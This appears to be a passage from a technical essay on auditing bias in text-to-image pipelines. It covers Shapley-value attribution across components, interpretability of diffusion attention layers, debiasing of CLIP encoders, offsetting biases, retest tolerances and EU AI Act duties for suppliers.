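On its own, the biased encoder lowers the share of women by 8 points, and the biased scorer lowers it by 6. If the two effects simply added up, the share would be 34 per cent with both present, but it is 27 per cent. The other 7 points come from the interaction between the two components. For example, the biased encoder might lead the generator to draw women doctors without stethoscopes, and the biased scorer might then reject those pictures.

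Adding percentages when the effects multiply can create an apparent interaction. Here, multiplying the odds, as in the earlier rule for filters, also predicts about 34 per cent, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap.

If an auditor tests only one component at a time, the result depends on the pipeline they start with. Adding the biased encoder lowers the score by 8 points in an otherwise neutral pipeline, but by 15 points in one that already has the biased scorer. Both numbers are correct, but each measures the encoder's effect only in that pipeline.

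Measuring an interaction also takes many pictures, because the estimate combines the errors of four shares. With 400 selected pictures in each cell, the margin of error is about 9.5 points, larger than the interaction. Detecting a 7-point interaction 80% of the time would take about 1,500 pictures per cell. Shared seeds can reduce these numbers, and the two scorers can choose from the same candidates.

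### Dividing the total between components

The two biased components together lower the share of women by 21 points, from 48 to 27 per cent. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players in a game should divide a joint payoff, gives one way to divide those points. It averages each component's effect over every order in which the components could be added:

| Order | Encoder's effect | Scorer's effect |
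|---|---|---|
| Encoder added first | 8 | 13 |
| Scorer added first | 15 | 6 |
| Average | 11.5 | 9.5 |

The order here has nothing to do with the order in which the components run. For $n$ components, let $v(S)$ be the drop in the share of women when the components in set $S$ are biased and the others are neutral. Component $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

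where $N$ is the full set of components. *FairSHAP* (2025) lists the properties that make this rule unique. The parts add up to the total, components with identical effects get equal parts, and a component that never changes anything gets zero. The values are also additive, so the split for an average over several prompts is the average of the splits for each prompt. The cost rises quickly, since five components require 32 versions of the pipeline.

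Other researchers have used Shapley values to explain unfairness in simpler systems. *Who's responsible?* (2019) compared two algorithms whose fairness differed by 22.9 points and attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and the rest to the training data. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) divided gender unfairness in a census dataset among features such as age, working hours and marital status. An auditor could not tell from a breakdown by feature which component of a pipeline to replace.

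In the doctor example, the split fairly summarises how much each component matters across the four versions of the pipeline, but it doesn't predict the effect of repairing just one component. Neutralising the encoder in the full pipeline raises the share of women by 15 points, compared with 11.5 in the split, and neutralising the scorer raises it by 13, compared with 9.5. These gains add up to 28 points, more than the drop of 21, because each repair removes the interaction and the sum therefore counts it twice.

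The split also depends on the neutral versions, so a different replacement for the encoder could change every number. A bias that all four versions share doesn't appear in the split. For example, the 2 points between 48 and 50 per cent might come from the generator. A value of zero doesn't prove that a component is harmless, since one that raises the share by 5 points alone and lowers it by 5 alongside another component would also get zero. The larger value doesn't show whose fault the bias is, because the scorer's developers may have known about its bias while the encoder's developers could not have known about theirs.

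The auditor should be especially careful about ranking the components. With two components, their Shapley values differ by the same amount as the two cells in which only one component is biased, here 42 and 40 per cent. With 400 pictures in each cell, that 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the auditor couldn't tell which component matters more. Publishing the shares for all four cells alongside the Shapley values lets readers check this.

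### When the generator has learned to use one encoder

An auditor often can't swap the text encoder, because the generator was trained on only one encoder's embeddings. The generator in Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, can't use OpenCLIP's embeddings. Version 2.0 uses OpenCLIP, but comparing it with version 1.4 doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the generator and its training also changed.

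Neutralising the embedding avoids this problem, but the result is hard to interpret. If removing the gender direction brings more women into the pictures, the new embedding may only be compensating for a bias in the generator, as a retrained encoder might. If the share of women doesn't change, the generator may have learned to infer gender from another part of the embedding.

Training a new generator, as in the earlier experiment with balanced pictures and biased embeddings, is more convincing but may not fully separate the two components. *LightFair* points out that the encoder's biases can pass into the generator during training. Part of the generator's bias may therefore come from the encoder, and experiments on the finished pipeline cannot measure how much.

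Anyone with access to DALL-E 2's components can run a cleaner test. Its prior turns a prompt for a picture of a doctor into an image embedding, which the decoder then turns into a picture. The auditor can keep one embedding and decode it 50 times with different noise. The prior determined the doctor's gender if all 50 pictures show a man, and the decoder did if about half do.

### Looking inside the generator

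Recent studies try to find which parts of a diffusion model determine the gender or race of the people it depicts. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" and labelled them with a CLIP-based classifier. They then tested how well a simple classifier could predict each label from each layer's activity during generation.

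Predictions were better after self-attention layers, in which regions of the unfinished picture exchange information, than after cross-attention layers, in which regions take in the prompt. To test whether this difference affected the pictures, the researchers shifted the activity of selected layers towards a randomly chosen gender for each batch. Their bias score was 0.564 without changes, 0.365 when they changed the activity after cross-attention, and 0.085 when they changed it after self-attention. If the score measures distance from an even split, the more common gender made up about 90, 76 and 56 per cent of the people, respectively.

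Self-attention also worked better for age and race. When the researchers fine-tuned the layers instead, self-attention had the advantage only for gender, so the result depends on the method. The result also doesn't prove that self-attention is the source of the bias. A prompt that doesn't mention gender has no gendered word for cross-attention to pass on, but the embedding of "doctor" can still carry a gender association. If that association enters through cross-attention and then spreads through self-attention, the later self-attention layers will be the best place to change the outcome even though the bias entered earlier.

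In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, which process words and picture regions together in the same attention layers. They generated two pictures from the same seed, with prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race. Early in generation, they copied the image part of one layer's output from the second run into the first, then measured how much closer the first picture came to the second. Four layers in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3 had much larger effects than the rest.

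The similarity measure covers the whole picture, so a layer can score well by transferring the background or the pose. Chen and colleagues assume that these stay fairly stable when only the demographic word changes. But Wu and colleagues found that changing a gendered word in older versions of Stable Diffusion also changed the objects in the picture and its layout. Counting how often the copied layer changes the person's perceived gender would be a more direct test.

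Zaleska and colleagues also warn that prompts naming a gender may reveal a different mechanism from the one that fills in gender by default. Their classifier could tell whether a picture came from an explicit prompt, such as "a photo of a man", or from the neutral prompt 62 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows some difference, but it may come from the kinds of pictures the two prompts produce rather than from separate mechanisms. Changes based on explicit prompts reduced gender bias as much as those based on neutral ones, so the difference mattered little in practice.

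For auditors, the most important finding in *FairFlow* may be that the text and the picture influence each other. In Stable Diffusion 3, the internal representation of a neutral prompt soon moved towards that of the stereotyped prompt and stayed there. Chen and colleagues interpret this as feedback, in which the emerging picture alters the representation of the words, which then reinforces the stereotype. They report that changing only the image side disrupts this process. If they are right, a text representation taken midway through generation already contains some of the generator's bias, so an auditor has to measure the encoder's output before generation begins.

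Other studies offer weaker evidence about the cause. *FAIRT2V* calls the text pathway the primary source of bias in video generators, but its evidence is the correlation between embeddings and output discussed earlier. *BiasMap* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion, words such as "nurse" and words for gender draw attention to overlapping parts of the picture. Some overlap is inevitable because both words describe the same person, so the overlap would suggest bias only if "nurse" overlapped more with "woman" than with "man" in comparable pictures.

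### When only the prompts and pictures are available

An outside auditor who can only send prompts and collect pictures can measure the bias of the whole product but usually can't tell which component caused it. As in the earlier hiring example, different combinations of stages can produce the same final share, and collecting more pictures doesn't remove this ambiguity.

In a small study, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E 3 favoured women. They observed that OpenAI changed the prompts before generation and suggested that this might be the reason. That is plausible, but OpenAI's own test of DALL-E 3 found 86 per cent men. The two tests used different prompts and possibly different versions, so the effect of the prompt changes could have varied, or something else could explain the difference.

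If the product returns its rewritten prompts or lets developers skip the rewriter, the auditor can still test the rewriter as described earlier. Otherwise, the auditor can check how often the pictures from a single request all show the same gender. Suppose a product returns four pictures per request, and half of all its pictures show women. If each picture's gender were determined independently, all four would match in about one request in eight. If they match in nine requests out of ten, something the four pictures share, such as a single rewritten prompt, probably determined the gender. The auditor should use the same user prompt every time, because a mixture of prompts for nurses and carpenters would produce many matching sets if the product tends to show nurses as women and carpenters as men.

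Auditors can also build a similar pipeline from open components and run the swaps there. This can show that a scorer could produce the observed skew, but not that the commercial product has such a scorer. Showing that would require the company to run the swap itself or give auditors access to the rejected candidates.

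## Correcting one component and testing again

Once an auditor has traced a skew to one component, the developers can repair that component and repeat the test it failed. Passing that test shows that the component has changed, but the pictures may look no different. For example, removing the system prompts of SANA and Qwen-Image changed their text embeddings much more than their pictures. A successful repair can also make the pictures worse if the old bias was cancelling another one. The developers therefore need to judge the repair by comparing finished pictures from before and after, using more prompts than they used to tune the repair.

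### Retraining the text encoder

The method in *LightFair* repairs the text encoder and leaves the generator's weights alone. It starts with pictures from prompts that state a gender, such as "Photo portrait of a female doctor", and averages their CLIP embeddings to get one centre for women and one for men. It then trains a small set of extra weights in the text encoder, so that the embedding of the neutral prompt moves to a point equally far from both centres. If $s_a$ is the cosine distance to the centre for group $a$, $\bar s$ is the average of these distances and $A$ is the set of groups, the main quantity to minimise is their standard deviation:

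$$\ell_o=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}(s_a-\bar s)^2}$$

For example, distances of 0.70 and 0.76 give 0.03. A second term makes prompts that state a gender fit their pictures equally well for women and men, and a third keeps the neutral embedding close to pictures of doctors in general. Without the third term, the bias fell only a little.

The original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising, when gender is barely visible in the picture, and the retrained encoder guides the rest. Using the retrained encoder earlier sometimes added stray objects.

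The researchers scored bias from 100 pictures per prompt and repeated the evaluation five times. Lower scores are better:

| Generator and prompts | Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, portrait template | Gender | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, portrait template | Race | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 30 prompts from a LAION dataset | Gender | 0.61 | 0.48 |
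| Stable Diffusion 1.5, two people | Gender | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, portrait template | Gender | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, portrait template | Race | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, two people | Gender | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, three people | Gender | 0.70 | 0.62 |

If the gender score is the gap between the shares of women and men, which would fit the paper's definition of fairness, the more common gender fell from about 87 to 65 per cent of the template pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. That is a large improvement, bigger than FairPro made on newer generators. Some repairs don't work. In the same comparison, a method called UCE, which edits the generator's cross-attention layers, slightly raised the gender score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, to 0.90.

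The gains are mostly much smaller on other prompts, although the researchers call their method equally effective there. On the LAION prompts, which look more like what people type, the score fell by 0.13 instead of 0.43, and the published spread around both scores is about twice that improvement. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score fell by 0.52 on the template but by only 0.11 for pictures of two people. An auditor who tested the repair only on "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person" would greatly overestimate how much it helps users.

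The paper also contains a theorem that, under certain assumptions, equal distances in the embedding space mean equal numbers of women and men in the pictures. The numbers remained far from equal, so either the training didn't fully equalise the distances or the assumptions don't hold in a real generator. In both cases, checking only the embedding would have given the wrong answer. The average CLIP score for fit to the prompt rose from 29.3 to 30.6. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because the training also used distances in CLIP's embeddings.

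### Removing the gender direction from CLIP

A cheaper repair needs no training. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues proposed putting the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female" into the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiplying every text embedding by

$$P=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

which removes whatever part of the embedding lies along those words. A further adjustment brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together. That is useful for neutral prompts and harmful for the user who asked for a female doctor, so a retest has to include explicit requests.

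Three studies have tried this projection on different systems, with mixed results. In the *LightFair* comparison, it lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's gender score from 0.85 to 0.43, but the images' fit to the prompt fell from 29.9 to 28.2. The version for race lowered the race score from 0.63 to 0.49, and one automatic quality score dropped from 5.12 to 3.57.

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, attribute a similar loss in CLIP itself to corrections that shift only the text embeddings or only the picture embeddings, which separates the matching pairs that CLIP's training brought together. They also found that the two sets of embeddings have different biases. In the CLIP model they probed, the picture embeddings linked men with careers, while the clearest biases in the text embeddings concerned science and race.

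With one CLIP model, the projection lowered a measure of gender skew in image search from 0.218 to 0.161, while accuracy at recognising everyday objects fell from 68.3 to 65.1 per cent. On a second collection of faces, the skew rose from 0.114 to 0.179. Zhang and colleagues' own method estimates the biased part of each text and image embedding, trains the two estimates to resemble each other, and subtracts each from its embedding. It cut the skew to 0.080 and left accuracy at 68.1 per cent.

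Correcting both the text and image embeddings isn't enough. An older method that deletes the same entries from both lowered a smaller CLIP model's accuracy by almost four points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the biases being in different entries in each embedding, which is plausible, although the methods they compare also differ in other ways.

None of their tests involved an image generator, and the consequences there depend on what the pipeline uses CLIP for. Stable Diffusion needs only the text encoder to draw a picture, so the generator must still be able to use the changed embeddings, but a mismatch with CLIP's image encoder doesn't matter directly. If the same copy of CLIP also scores the candidates or filters training data, a text-only repair will disturb those comparisons. It is safer to use the repaired encoder only for the task it was repaired for and to leave the scorer's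 copy unchanged until someone has tested it separately.

### A repair that works on one model and fails on the next

The third study shows how poorly such results transfer. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, applied the projection to CLIP and to OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. They measured how much more often each model matched one group's faces than another's with crime-related captions. A score of 1.19 means 119 per cent more often:

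| Model | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 1.19 | 0.11 | 1.81 | 2.95 |
| CLIP, large | 0.23 | 1.09 | 5.28 | 0.98 |
| OpenCLIP 400M, small | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.64 | 1.75 |
| OpenCLIP 400M, large | 2.18 | 0.12 | 2.76 | 4.31 |
| OpenCLIP 2B, small | 1.07 | 0.59 | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| OpenCLIP 2B, large | 2.65 | 0.79 | 4.02 | 6.84 |

The projection nearly removed the gender gap in the small CLIP model but increased it almost fivefold in the large one. It also worked well in the large OpenCLIP model trained on the same number of pairs, so the outcome doesn't depend on model size alone. The race gap grew in five of the six models.

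A gap can also shrink while harm increases. After the repair, the share of all faces that the small CLIP model matched to a crime-related caption rose from 8 to 28 per cent. The gap between women and men shrank partly because the model mislabelled many more of both.

These scores are ratios of sometimes very small shares, so a few dozen faces can change them a lot, and the test used cropped portraits rather than generated scenes. I would not put much weight on any single score. But the pattern supports Al Sahili and colleagues' advice to test a debiasing method on the exact model that the product will use. If the product moves from the small encoder to the large one, the earlier test result no longer applies, even if the debiasing method stays the same.

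### Offsetting one bias with another

Mandal and colleagues' idea of pairing a component that leans towards men with one that leans towards women avoids retraining altogether. Suppose a generator draws 40 women for every 60 men, and the scorer multiplies the odds of women to men by 1.5. By the odds rule, the selected pictures have odds of

$$\frac{40}{60}\times1.5=1$$

or an even split. The scorer's supplier then releases a new version with no gender preference, which has a factor of 1.0. It passes a test that the old version failed, and the pictures go back to 40 women for every 60 men. The old scorer with a balanced generator would give 60 per cent women instead, whether in an upgrade of this product or in a second one.

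Changing $N$ in best-of-$N$ selection can upset the balance between the generator's bias and the scorer's, even if neither model is updated. Suppose the generator produces 40 per cent women and 60 per cent men, and the scorer rates pictures of women 0.4 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores are normally distributed, the two biases almost exactly offset each other when the pipeline picks the best of four candidates. Women would make up about 45 per cent of the winners with the best of two, and about 57 per cent with the best of sixteen. An engineer who raised $N$ to improve picture quality would have no reason to expect this shift.

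Nor does one factor suit every prompt: if the generator already draws 80 per cent women among nurses, this scorer raises that to 86.

Offsetting can still be useful. A developer who rents a closed generator may have no other way to change what users see, and users benefit equally from a balanced set of pictures however the balance is achieved. Even the retrained encoder in *LightFair* may work partly by offsetting. An offset is dangerous mostly when it is hidden. Bias deliberately added to a scorer looks like a defect to the next person who tests it, and that person will probably remove it. Developers who use an offset do better to build it as a separate step that they can switch off, and to record the model versions, prompts and $N$ for which they set it.

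### What to rerun after a change

Every change calls for a new end-to-end count on a fixed set of prompts, including some that state an identity. The component tests then depend on what changed:

| Change | Tests to rerun besides the end-to-end count |
|---|---|
| Text encoder | Embedding comparison; fit to the prompt; tests of every other component that shares the encoder |
| Prompt rewriter or system prompt | Count of added demographic words, if there is rewritten text; all four types of prompt; refusals |
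| Generator | Shares before selection; labeller's error rates; scorer and safety filter on the new pictures |
| Scorer | Matched pairs; winners compared with candidates |
| $N$ | Winners compared with candidates at the new $N$ |
| Safety filter | Refusals and blocked pictures by group |
| Describer | How often descriptions preserve gender, race and age |
| Labeller | Old pictures, labelled again with the new labeller |

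A new generator takes the most work to test because its images may have a different style, which can change the behaviour of every model that processes them. A new scorer takes the least work. If the auditor saved the rejected candidates, the new scorer can rank the old batches without anyone generating or labelling more images. The auditor can also test a smaller $N$ without new images or labels by taking random subsets of each saved batch.

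The tolerance needs two limits, both set before the retest. One limits how far a group's share may differ from the reference distribution, and the other limits how far it may move from the last version that passed a full audit. Five percentage points is a workable limit on movement for the most important prompts. If each version were compared only with the previous one, small changes could add up. For example, four updates that each lowered women's share by 4 points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 16.

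Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a change was harmless. With 400 pictures from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so a shift of 5 points remains possible even if the two results are identical. For a share near 50 per cent, showing that the shift is smaller than 5 points takes about 2,100 pictures from each version, if the true share hasn't moved and the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of success. Using the same seeds for both versions greatly reduces this number when the change is small. If only one seed in ten produces a person of a different perceived gender after the update, about 420 pairs are enough. Few auditors can test every prompt this thoroughly, so they can reasonably use fewer pictures for the rest and report a result as inconclusive when its confidence interval crosses the 5-point limit.

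The report on a retest should give:

- the old and new versions, settings and $N$, and the date of the change
- the tolerance, and when the auditor set it
- the shares for each prompt before and after, with intervals, and the labeller's error rates for both versions
- results for attributes that the repair didn't target, explicit requests, refusals and picture quality
- any offset still in use, and which components it depends on

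Hosted models can change without notice, so the auditor also needs a small routine check, perhaps 100 pictures a month for each of a few prompts. A check of this size would miss a shift of 5 percentage points but would usually catch a shift of 20.

### When the parts come from different suppliers

A company may rent its generator from one supplier and its rewriter from another, and use a free scorer. To compare a component before and after an update, the auditor needs both versions to be available at the same time, if only for a few weeks. Once the supplier withdraws the old version, the auditor has only the pictures saved from it. The auditor also needs exact version names, advance notice of updates, the outputs that pass between components, and some way to run the pipeline with one component replaced. An auditor who has the weights can get most of this without the supplier's help. For a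 closed component, the supplier can run the swap on the auditor's prompts and seeds and return the pictures, which reveals much less about the model than sharing its weights.

The European Union's AI Act gives some companies a right to such help, but mainly for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists recruitment software and exam scoring among the high-risk uses. A product that generates pictures of doctors for posters would not normally count as high-risk, but a recruitment tool that used the same vision-language model to assess applicants probably would.

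The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current wording, as amended in 2026. The provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that puts it on the market, must sign a written agreement with each supplier whose model, tool or component it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption matters little for an open scorer, because an auditor can download and test the scorer, though its training data may still be unavailable.

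The duties don't yet apply to most of these systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment postponed both dates, partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so suppliers and customers still have little official guidance on what counts as a sufficient bias test.

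Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, again with an exemption for most open models. A company that doesn't get this documentation can now complain to the Commission through the route described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A large commercial image generator may well count as a general-purpose model, but a small scorer probably doesn't.

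Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, lists what suppliers of high-risk systems could usefully share, including the results of bias assessments, gaps in the training data, the scope of their tests, logs, and notice of updates. But companies often don't know all their suppliers. A firm that sells a recruitment tool may have a contract with a cloud platform but none with the maker of the tool's underlying model or with whoever trained that model's encoder. Schnurr therefore proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts and placing the legal duty only on suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system.

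This is more practical than asking every firm to find every upstream supplier, but details can get lost at each link, and the limit would mean that an encoder's maker has no duty to the firm at the end of the chain. Large suppliers would benefit from such a narrow duty, and Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Some members supported or contributed to the series. Schnurr's suggestion that a trusted third party could check sensitive information is more clearly useful to auditors, because the third party could swap components without exposing the supplier's model.

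In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 Generative AI Profile lists the integration of third-party components as a risk, but following it is voluntary. For most image products in any country, access therefore depends on the contract, and the buyer has the most leverage before signing it.

### Who answers for the result

For a high-risk system in the EU, the provider is responsible for the whole system, even if an upstream scorer caused the skew. Suppliers are responsible for the help their agreements require them to give. This division is sensible because only the provider chooses how to combine the components and can test the combination. An upstream supplier can't know that its scorer will be paired with a generator that draws women badly.

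A repair can shift this responsibility to the company that makes it. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. So a customer who replaces the scorer in a recruitment tool to make it fairer could take on the legal duties for the entire tool, if the replacement counts as a substantial modification. The customer would be wise to settle that question with the original provider before making the change.
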